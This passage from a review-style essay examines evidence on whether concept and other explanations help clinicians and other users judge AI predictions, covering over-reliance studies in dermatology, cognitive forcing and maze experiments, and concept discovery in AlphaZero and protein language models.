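In both studies, all clinicians saw the lesions first without explanations and later with them. No group saw the labels alone twice, so the difference between the two phases could come from the explanations or from doing the task again.

Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, citing research on radiologists. That makes it less likely that participants remembered particular lesions, but people can still learn from a first phase by getting used to the software and forming an opinion of the model. In the 2024 study, the first phase also gave clinicians practice with the same list of criteria that the model later used in its explanations.

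Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the effect of the explanations in the eye-tracking study from the effect of doing the task a second time. If repetition alone raised accuracy by 1.5 points, the explanations would account for only 1.3 of the 2.8-point gain. But if participants were bored the second time and lost a point through carelessness, the explanations would have added 3.8 points. The usual solution is to show the explanations first to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

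The choice of images also limits how far the result generalizes. All 76 dermatologists judged sets drawn from the same 48 lesions, and the p value reflects variation between dermatologists, not between lesions, so a few images with unusually helpful explanations could account for much of the gain. Half of the lesions in these tests were melanomas, and the dermatologists had no patient history, whereas doctors in a clinic see mostly harmless moles and know the patient's history.

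### Agreeing with a model that is often wrong

The dermatology study by Furby and colleagues let doctors edit the concepts, which neither melanoma study did. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees each diagnosed ten images as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw a bottleneck model's label and its values for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and half also saw heat maps. The model had been right on 88% of its test images but was right on only seven of these ten.

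In the 88 diagnoses where doctors did not change the concepts, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time. Furby and colleagues interpret this as over-trust, because the doctors agreed with the model more often than it was right. This is a reasonable suspicion, since a doctor who accepted every correct diagnosis and rejected every wrong one would have agreed with the model 70% of the time.

But agreement doesn't show that the model influenced anyone. A doctor who ignores the model could correctly diagnose the seven images it gets right and two of the three it gets wrong, then make the same mistake as the model on the last one, a deceptive lesion. She would agree with it on eight images out of ten without relying on it. The researchers can't rule this out because they did not collect the doctors' diagnoses without AI.

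Other results from the study make it unlikely that the doctors relied blindly on the model. They were right 78.3% of the time, so they overruled some of its errors. They also reported giving its predictions little weight, although people can misjudge what influenced them.

When doctors edited a concept, they agreed with the model's original label less often, in 65.6% of cases. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing helped the doctors calibrate their trust, because this agreement rate is close to the model's accuracy of 70%. But as in the sparrow experiment, the doctors may have edited because they already had doubts, and an agreement rate close to the model's accuracy doesn't prove that they judged well. Accuracy was almost the same with edits (78.6%) as without (78.0%). Two doctors made nearly 60 of the 93 edits, so the comparison depends heavily on them.

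The doctors' edits tended to bring the concept values closer to the annotations. But most edits did not improve the model's diagnoses, and only 14 of the 93 changed a diagnosis. The doctors could evidently recognise the concepts, but the ones they corrected had little influence on the model's diagnoses.

### Preference, belief and accuracy

Studies in other specialties are hard to compare because some measure which explanation clinicians prefer, some whether clinicians believe the explanation helps, and others whether their diagnoses improve. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Thirty-seven tested heat maps or similar methods, 11 tested examples or altered images, and only six tested concepts.

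In one of the six, Storås and colleagues (2025) asked five gastroenterologists about explanations of a model that detects disease in images of the digestive tract. The gastroenterologists considered concepts more clinically relevant than heat maps. But a doctor may prefer an explanation because it uses her own vocabulary, whether or not it helps her find disease.

The largest of the concept studies mainly measured what clinicians thought of the explanations. Bashir and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of fetal ultrasound scans with 46 clinicians in six hospitals. The explanations described anatomical landmarks and image quality, and clinicians judged them useful in 75% of cases. Ud Din and colleagues rate this study highly, but they classify it under comprehension and usefulness, not under diagnostic accuracy. It shows that concept explanations can be acceptable in real hospitals, but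 not whether they helped clinicians read scans more accurately.

Clinicians can misjudge explanations. In another study in the review, 27 eye specialists rated how well they understood six kinds of AI output and often overestimated their understanding. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy but had no significant effect on trust.

The most encouraging evidence on accuracy comes from Hamm and colleagues (2023), who gave seven radiologists interactive concept explanations of prostate scans. According to a review by Ud Din and colleagues, the explanations improved the accuracy of the radiologists' PI-RADS scores, the standard rating of how suspicious a prostate lesion looks. In a different study, ten radiologists gave heat maps for prostate scans poor ratings, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places, and related work found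 that heat maps did not improve the detection of lesions. Ud Din and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that the type of explanation matters. However, the studies had different designs, and a heat map may mark the wrong place because the model is weak rather than because heat maps are a weak form of explanation.

### Ten evaluators and the review's verdict

Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however well it was designed. Studies with 10 to 19 can be rated moderate at best, and only those with 20 or more can be rated low risk. The reviewers call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary, but base them on research suggesting that a panel needs about ten experts to reach a stable consensus and that interviewers need about 12 people to hear the full range of views.

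The studies of five gastroenterologists and seven radiologists both have a high risk of bias under this rule, as do about 60% of the studies in the review. Only eight studies were rated low-risk. The rule rightly discourages generalising from a few colleagues at one hospital. But a small sample mainly makes a result imprecise, and adding participants does not fix a flawed design. The two melanoma studies by Chanda's group each had well over 20 participants, but they cannot separate the effect of explanations from the effect of repetition.

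In their review, Ud Din and colleagues conclude that no single type of explanation is the most useful. Heat maps tend to improve clinicians' opinions of a system but rarely their diagnoses. Explanations that use examples or concepts look more promising, though the reviewers warn that the studies differ too much to compare directly.

For concepts, the evidence for this promise is one large study of perceived usefulness and several very small ones. The review omits both melanoma studies, one of which found no significant gain in accuracy and the other a small gain. It also discusses a less favourable result under heat maps, although the explanations were scores for named attributes and typical examples. In that study, six clinicians became more confident in the model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

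The reviewers also counted 23 positive effects among the 34 studies that measured clinical decisions directly. But some of them compared AI plus an explanation with no AI at all, so the benefit may have come from the AI's label rather than the explanation. In one such study, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the label alone and 88.5% with a label and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map was not significant. The 2024 melanoma study found nearly the same pattern, although its explanations used clinical criteria instead of a heat map.

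### Differences between clinicians

An average effect near zero can mean that an explanation does nothing, or that it helps some clinicians and harms others. When Nicolson tested prototype explanations with ten sonographers, the effect varied from one sonographer to another. A prototype explanation compares parts of the new image with typical examples that the model learned in training. As with similar past cases, the user has to work out for herself what they have in common.

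Chance could explain much of the variation in how concept explanations affected individual clinicians in the melanoma studies. In the 2024 study, accuracy improved with explanations for 52 clinicians and declined for 34. But with only 15 images each, one changed answer moves a clinician's score by about seven points, so many scores would rise or fall even if explanations had no effect on anyone. To find out whether a particular dermatologist benefits, a hospital would have to test her on many more lesions, with explanations on a random half of them.

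## Why can an explanation make people accept wrong answers, and what prevents it?

In some experiments, people accepted more wrong advice when it came with reasons, even though designers add explanations partly to help users catch the model's mistakes. In the 2024 melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues found that explanations raised clinicians' trust but hardly changed their accuracy. People may assume a model is competent because it gives reasons, whatever those reasons are. Familiar terms may confirm a first impression that the user would otherwise have questioned. Checking an explanation may also take more effort than accepting the answer.

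Early experiments could not show much about whether explanations make people accept wrong answers. The AI was usually far more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it more also improved their results. Bansal and colleagues (2021) therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. According to the summary of this work in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong predictions, and people did no better than with the prediction alone. Even explanations written by humans had this effect. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have without the AI.

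### Four ways of explaining a skin diagnosis

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several kinds of explanation in a study of 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The figures below are from this preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published the final paper in August 2026.

Each participant saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with one of three additions: a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation generated by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. None of these was a concept explanation. The written ones came closest because they used terms such as "irregular border", but GPT-4V generated them to justify a prediction that a separate classifier had already made.

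The lay participants judged whether photographs showed melanoma or an ordinary mole. Each saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right on ten. Its help raised their average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%.

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
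| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding a written explanation raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. Written explanations improved accuracy overall only because the AI was right five times out of six. If people responded the same way to a less accurate model, the advantage would disappear once the model's accuracy fell to about 58%.

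The four kinds of support did not differ significantly overall, but the extra harm from written explanations when the AI was wrong was significant (p = .035). Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, repeats the figures of about 13% and 21% in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, its account of the published paper.

### Were the doctors really resistant?

The physicians had a harder task. They looked at photographs of many skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by about 21 percentage points. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that expertise protects doctors from bad advice.

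But an accuracy of 11.5% cannot fall very far. The AI was also right in about 79% of cases, so a doctor who always copied it would have been far more accurate than the physicians, who reached 33% with its help, or about 60% if any of their three diagnoses counted. Their slowness to adopt the AI's diagnosis may have protected them from some errors, but it also made them miss many right answers.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence for the role of expertise. The students were more often "deferential", meaning they gave right answers only when the AI was right. However, a weak diagnostician can meet this definition while ignoring the AI, because she gets the hard cases wrong anyway. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice (among lay people, 65.8% against 72.5%).

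Accounts of the study differ on whether explanations helped the doctors. The preprint's abstract describes experienced physicians as benefiting whether or not the AI was right. Zewe's MIT News report, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, states that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, the prediction alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 points and the written explanation raised it by 17.7. That gap is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a 20.7-point disadvantage for written explanations to a 4.4-point advantage. Written explanations did bring the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI.

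### Reasons that sound right

Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations in the study. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, written explanations still helped lay people about 12 points more than heat maps and about 9 points more than similar images. The explanations were poor in all three groups, so people seem to have responded to their form rather than their content. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites earlier research in which giving an explanation increased trust regardless of its quality.

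Familiar terms can mislead. In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, the classifier labelled an irregular but benign mole as melanoma, and the language model wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a well-known warning sign, and a reader who looks for it in an irregular mole will probably find some. The researchers report that the language model rarely invented clinical signs but often mentioned ones that were only partly present or hard to see. They suggest that naming a feature leads people to reinterpret an ambiguous image to fit.

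This is an interpretation of examples, and the experiment did not test it separately. But it is a serious concern for concept explanations, because their designers choose terms that users already know. A short list of concepts may be less persuasive than a paragraph of fluent prose, but users can still learn from it what to look for.

### When an explanation makes an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the user verify the answer. Their main example is a maze in which the user has to decide whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Finding a path may take a long search, but if the AI draws one, the user only has to follow it and check for walls.

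Even a poor model can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Suppose a person sorts images into 1,000 classes with 80% accuracy and the AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let her recognise every right answer. She accepts those and solves the rest herself, so her expected accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

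Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. Explanations led to complementary performance, meaning that people with AI help beat both the AI alone and unaided people, in only five tasks. These were the same five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. In three other tasks, people with explanations also achieved complementary performance, but so did people who saw only predictions and confidence scores. The pattern closely fits their argument, but they judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known.

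How well a concept explanation helps users catch wrong answers depends on how easily they can check the concept and how strongly it indicates the answer. If a user can see that a sparrow's chest is striped and knows that only one of the two candidate species has stripes, they can check the answer by looking at the chest. A dermatologist can also see a grey pattern in a mole, but if some harmless moles have it too, the pattern doesn't settle the diagnosis.

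A user has to read the email and use her judgement to decide whether a concept such as "routine tone" applies, and by then she could have judged the email without the model. The concept may also be correct while the answer is wrong, because a fraudster can imitate the style of an accounts department. Fok and Weld call such explanations "plausible but wrong". A user may also spot a false concept alongside a correct answer, and then she either rejects the answer or has to solve the problem from scratch. In the fraud example, phoning the supplier would settle the matter, but the concept list doesn't make that any easier.

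Some evidence doesn't fit this argument. In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, concepts significantly helped people resist wrong advice about emails but not about sparrows, even though the sparrow concepts were easier to check.

Fok and Weld also claim that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. For example, a valid path through a maze proves that the exit is reachable, however the AI found it. But most concept lists don't prove the answer. A user who can't verify a diagnosis has to decide how far to trust the model's reasoning, so she needs to know what that reasoning was.

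### Testing the effort account with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so over-reliance is partly a choice. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of emails, checking its concepts takes 20 seconds, and a check catches half of the errors. An analyst would have to check 40 emails, on average, to catch one mistake, which takes over 13 minutes. That may well be worth it to a company that could lose thousands from a mistake, but not to an analyst whose manager counts only how many emails she clears.

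The researchers tested their account in five experiments with 731 online workers. In the first, 340 people looked for the right exit from small, medium or large mazes. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Half of the participants saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

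Without the highlighted path, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones. The path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy there. The effort account predicts the results for the small and largest mazes, because solving a small maze takes little more work than checking a path through it, while solving a large one takes much more. The researchers had expected an effect in medium mazes too.

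The next two experiments varied how hard the explanation was to follow. Written directions such as "left, up, right, up" did not reduce over-reliance, even though they described the same kind of path as the highlighting. Explanations that were easier to check reduced it more. In a fourth experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for being right. In the last experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

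These experiments show that effort matters, but they do not rule out the other causes. The researchers removed cues that might affect trust, for instance by calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and not stating its accuracy. A maze also has a clear solution that anyone can check, unlike most decisions in medicine.

### How people and AI perform together on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in 2024. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

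*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that this second result depends heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses occurred in decision tasks, while people and AI did better together at creating content. It also reports that the average loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

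A newer synthesis of 420 papers shows that the problem persists with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People working with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the people or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second result is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measured the AI alone.

The gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = .002). The gain would also be larger if explanations made people follow a stronger AI more often, so this result doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

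### Deciding before seeing the advice

The best-known remedy for over-reliance is cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people have to think before accepting an answer. The software may require users to make an initial decision before it shows its advice, or make them wait for the explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment with 199 people that compared three such designs with ordinary explanations. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance, and it helped people more if they enjoyed demanding mental work.

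According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, cognitive forcing also reduced reliance on correct predictions. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its software by user satisfaction would probably reject the most effective version. Fok and Weld add that cognitive forcing makes decisions slower and more tiring. If giving a first answer adds 15 seconds per image, a doctor who reads 100 images a day spends 25 more minutes on them, even though she and the model would have agreed on many of them anyway.

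Xu and colleagues also recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Their evidence is mixed. Half of the participants saw the AI's advice first, and their final accuracy did not differ significantly from that of participants who decided first. Among doctors with written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. But the 153 doctors were spread over eight groups, so this is a difference of about four people. Among lay people, the share was 8.4 points higher on average, which was not significant.

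Having people decide before they see the AI's advice does not prevent over-reliance either. The losses in the table above are changes from initial answers given without AI, so many people abandoned right answers they had already given. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 reliance experiments had more than one step, typically a first answer followed by advice. The over-reliance in those experiments therefore occurred with this safeguard largely in place, and it may be worse in workplaces where the advice is on the screen from the start. Across the review, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

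A remedy for over-reliance can do harm where people already follow the AI too little. Vasconcelos and colleagues call over-reliance the most frequent error in experiments, but *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review that found under-reliance to be more common. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), contrastive explanations, which give the model's reason for choosing one answer over another, reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

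### Hiding the answer or part of the explanation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that even with cognitive forcing, a system explains only its own answer, so a person who doubts that answer gets no help with the alternatives. The paper proposes software that helps people weigh several hypotheses instead. For example, a fraud model could list the concepts that point to fraud next to those that point to a genuine email, without giving a label.

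There is some evidence that hiding the AI's answer helps. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analyses 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI answered 46 correctly. One form of assistance that showed people the AI's answers raised their accuracy where the AI was right, but not meaningfully where it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people instead answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers.

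A bottleneck model could work the same way if users judged the concepts themselves and the predictor computed the answer from their judgements. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that judging a long list of concepts takes time.

Showing only part of an explanation can make it easier to check. In some versions of the maze task, the highlighted path stopped or turned blue at the first wall it crossed, which made the mistake easy to see. But the software could do this only because the researchers knew where the error was. That information is usually unavailable when a concept model makes a mistake, and a shortened list of concepts may hide the evidence against the model's answer, as with selective concept models.

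An explanation could instead list the most doubtful concepts first. A user would see a concept with a probability of 0.55 before one with 0.98, and could spend her time where a mistake is most likely. This should reduce the effort of checking if the encoder's probabilities are well calibrated. If the encoder is confidently wrong, the mistake will appear late in the list, where she is less likely to look. The maze experiments did not test this design, because their explanations contained no probabilities.

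Showing explanations only on request saves time in routine cases but adds a step for anyone who wants to check the answer. If people accept answers because checking takes effort, those most inclined to accept will be the least likely to ask for an explanation. Two of the five successful tasks on Fok and Weld's list used interactive explanations, both to help people answer multiple-choice questions. But Fok and Weld warn that interactive explanations often take more time and effort and can reinforce existing biases. Xu and colleagues suggest showing clinicians more evidence when their first diagnosis differs from the AI's. That would save time, but it would not help when the clinician and the AI have made the same mistake.

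### Practising on the model's mistakes

Users can also learn in advance where a model tends to fail. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2019 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people performed better with an AI when they understood its strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI was no more accurate.

Seeing the AI make a few mistakes is probably not enough to stop people from accepting its wrong answers. In the first maze experiment, participants with small and medium mazes practised on ten examples, and feedback showed that the AI was wrong on two. They still accepted more wrong answers when the mazes were harder. Everyone had this practice, so the experiment cannot show whether over-reliance would have been worse without it.

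Practice is more promising when the AI's mistakes have a pattern people can recognise. In Xu and colleagues' examples, the AI tended to do better than people when the signs of a disease were subtle, but struggled with atypical symptoms and unexpected features in the image. A doctor who practised on such images might learn to check the AI's answer more carefully when a case looks unusual. She would need to practise again whenever the developer retrained the model, because its mistakes might then follow a different pattern.

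## Can scientists rely on concepts found in a model?

The doctors and email users in the earlier experiments could compare a model's concepts with what they already knew. A scientist may instead be looking for a concept that people do not have yet. Scientists cannot test such a concept by checking it against existing knowledge, because a match would mean the concept is not new. A pattern in the model that matches nothing known could be either a discovery or noise.

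Scientists need evidence from outside the explanation to tell a discovery from noise. For example, the concept might help people solve problems they used to get wrong, or predict measurements that were not used to find it.

### Searching AlphaZero for new chess ideas

Chess suits such a test because people have studied it for centuries and computers now play it better than any person. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) showed that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The figures below come from the version published in 2025, *Bridging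 the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

As in TCAV, each concept is a vector in the network's activations. But TCAV starts from labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of an unknown concept. The researchers used AlphaZero's own search instead. Before each move, the program explores many possible continuations and picks the one it rates best. The researchers compared this line of play with one that it rated worse, and looked for a vector v that satisfies a condition at every step t:

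v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺ is the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ is those along the rejected one, so the concept must be at least as strong in the chosen line. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors can satisfy one comparison. For example, if the activations are (3, 1, 2) on the chosen line and (1, 1, 4) on the rejected one, both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1) satisfy the inequality. The researchers therefore added comparisons with lines that branch off at later moves and preferred vectors that use few activations.

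They searched only positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas the program learned late in training. Then they applied two filters.

The first was teachability. For each vector, the researchers collected other positions that met its conditions. They needed a "student" that did not yet have the concept, so they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. This requirement eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. The researchers then trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It learned faster than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. However, it also did better on random test positions, so the concept's positions may have been better training material for chess in general.

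The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activation from each set. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately than the grandmasters' patterns did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors. An idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could also pass this filter.

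### Teaching the grandmasters

The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural developing move with his bishop. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, the weakness allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for a long-term advantage.

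A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, but its own counts work out at about 9 points.

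Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which measures how much the average varies by chance. That figure is too small to fit their counts. Scores change by whole puzzles, so eight rises and two falls among 13 concepts produce a standard error of at least 0.3. With a standard error of 0.3, the gain would still be statistically significant, but the true average could be anything from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. Even this range may be too narrow, because it treats the 13 concepts as independent although only four people supplied the answers.

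The experiment had no control group, so it cannot show why the scores rose. Schut and colleagues concede that the players may have learned to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, though they argue that players at this level already do this. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, despite the random split. The researchers could have tested each grandmaster on another player's concepts as well. If the scores had risen equally on those, that would have suggested the players had learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the specific concepts they were taught.

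Anyone can measure AlphaZero's strength by the games it wins, without explaining how it plays. The comparison between students gives some independent evidence that the vectors pick out useful lessons. But there is no such evidence that grandmasters learned these particular concepts, and Schut and colleagues rightly call their result a proof of concept.

### A protein model with known concepts

Biologists can also build a model around concepts they already have. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in amino acids that its developers have hidden. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built one with 718 concepts. Some are database annotations, such as a protein's function, and others can be calculated from the sequence with software, such as molecular weight.

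The model predicts a value for each concept and chooses the missing amino acids using a weighted sum of those values. A biologist can therefore look up which concepts favour a particular amino acid. But the sum also includes unnamed units, like those in Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model. A training penalty makes these units more likely to carry different information from the named concepts, though Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee this.

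To test whether users could control the model, the researchers hid 5% of a protein's amino acids (25 at most), raised or lowered one concept value, and had the model fill in the hidden amino acids. They tested 14 properties that have a formula and recalculated each one from the new sequence. The properties changed three times as much as in comparable models without a bottleneck. The formulas do not use the model's own concept values, so this is independent evidence that the controls work.

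Changing a sequence's score on one of the 14 properties is not evidence that the resulting protein folds and functions. One property is the average of a fixed score for how strongly each amino acid repels water. Isoleucine scores 4.5 and lysine −3.9, so replacing an isoleucine with a lysine in a chain of 100 amino acids lowers the average by 0.084. Anyone could make that change by hand, but it is harder to keep the protein folding and functioning. The researchers used another language model to estimate how plausible each sequence was, but a laboratory would have to make the protein to test whether it works.

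### Features without names

Ismail and colleagues chose their concepts in advance, but a sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts without a predefined list. It is a second network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a very large set. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends it for finding concepts that people do not yet know.

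Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 40,960 features, about 46 of which are active at any one amino acid. For each of 270 known motifs, which are short sequence patterns with a biological function, they picked the feature that best separated the amino acids inside the motif from those outside. The median AUROC was 0.88.

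Picking the best of so many features makes chance matches likely. If each feature had a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing to match a given motif, about 41 would do so by chance alone. Hou and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out motifs with fewer than 20 annotated amino acids. Only 146 features closely matched a known motif, whereas about 6,400 were active on coherent stretches of motif length. Some of the others may correspond to undiscovered motifs, but comparing them with a database of known motifs cannot show which.

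The researchers also used laboratory measurements of how mutations affect the stability of 412 protein domains, the units into which proteins fold. They selected 1,404 features using 70% of the domains and tested them on the rest. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for the original protein model on the full set. This is independent evidence that the selected features together carry information about stability, but it doesn't show what any one feature represents.

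Naming thousands of features by hand is impractical, so developers automate it. The non-profit research organisation Biohub has published about 16,000 features from its protein model ESMC. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents wrote the descriptions. Biohub says its software maps the features onto known biology from protein databases. This helps biologists find familiar things, but a feature for something unknown may well get the name of the most similar known thing.

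Other researchers have tested one such name, given to a feature of Evo 2, a model of DNA. The model's developers had associated the feature with prophages, which are stretches of virus DNA inside a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested the feature on a new set of genomes. It was active almost only on the prophages in some genomes, but noisy or active in the wrong places in others. The feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while a classifier trained on Evo 2's output scored 0.680. The name was a good first guess, but a biologist could not rely on it for every genome.

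A feature can also match known biology without capturing what causes what. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined two models of gene activity in single cells and found that 29–59% of their features matched entries in biological databases. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, switched off features in the same models and recorded the effects on later features. The direction of these effects matched data from experiments that turn down individual genes in 56.4% of cases, when about 50% would be expected by chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the models reflect which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. A drug developer who mistook shared activity for control could choose the wrong target.

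### From a model to a testable hypothesis

It is still hard to find cases in which a model's features suggested a new hypothesis that a laboratory then tested by experiment. The closest is a finding about Alzheimer's disease that the company Goodfire describes in *Life Sciences*. Its researchers examined a model trained to detect the disease from blood samples and found that it relied mainly on the lengths of DNA fragments. They then built a simple classifier based on fragment length. Goodfire reports that the classifier also worked on an independent group of patients and outperformed earlier kinds of biomarker.

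The test on the second group of patients checks whether fragment length helps to identify the disease, but not whether the original model relied on it, because the simple classifier would work just as well if the model had used something else. The test also doesn't explain why the disease would change the fragments. Goodfire's business is interpreting AI models, so a replication by an outside team would be stronger evidence.

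Laboratory success is also not always evidence that an explanation is correct. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that Biohub's ESMFold2 model generated proteins that bound strongly to five disease targets in laboratory tests. Those tests show that the designs work, but the results would have been the same if every feature name in ESMC were wrong.

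### Do AI tools create illusions of understanding?

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do. They start from the fact that no scientist can check everything. Scientists therefore depend on what others know, and this division of labour lets science progress, but each has to decide whom to trust.

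Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists are likely to extend this trust to AI. They cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when tasks seemed objective or difficult, or when their workload was high. Research has all these features. This argument generalizes from people to scientists, and scientists who know how a tool fails may be more cautious. But Messeri and Crockett point out that the risk can grow when scientists use AI outside their own field, where they are less able to notice results that are too good to be true.

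The next premise is that people mistake access to knowledge for understanding. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher, even though they had learned nothing else about it. In others, people overestimated their knowledge after searching the internet or answering questions with AI help. A scientist could reply that research differs from a questionnaire because a failed experiment eventually exposes false confidence, but this happens only if someone runs the experiment.

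Messeri and Crockett apply this to prediction. The user of a model that predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy may feel that she can now explain the phenomenon, even if the model bears little relation to the process that produces it. They concede that the tension between prediction and explanation is much older than AI, but they expect scientists to use AI tools more widely than earlier ones and to start treating them as collaborators.

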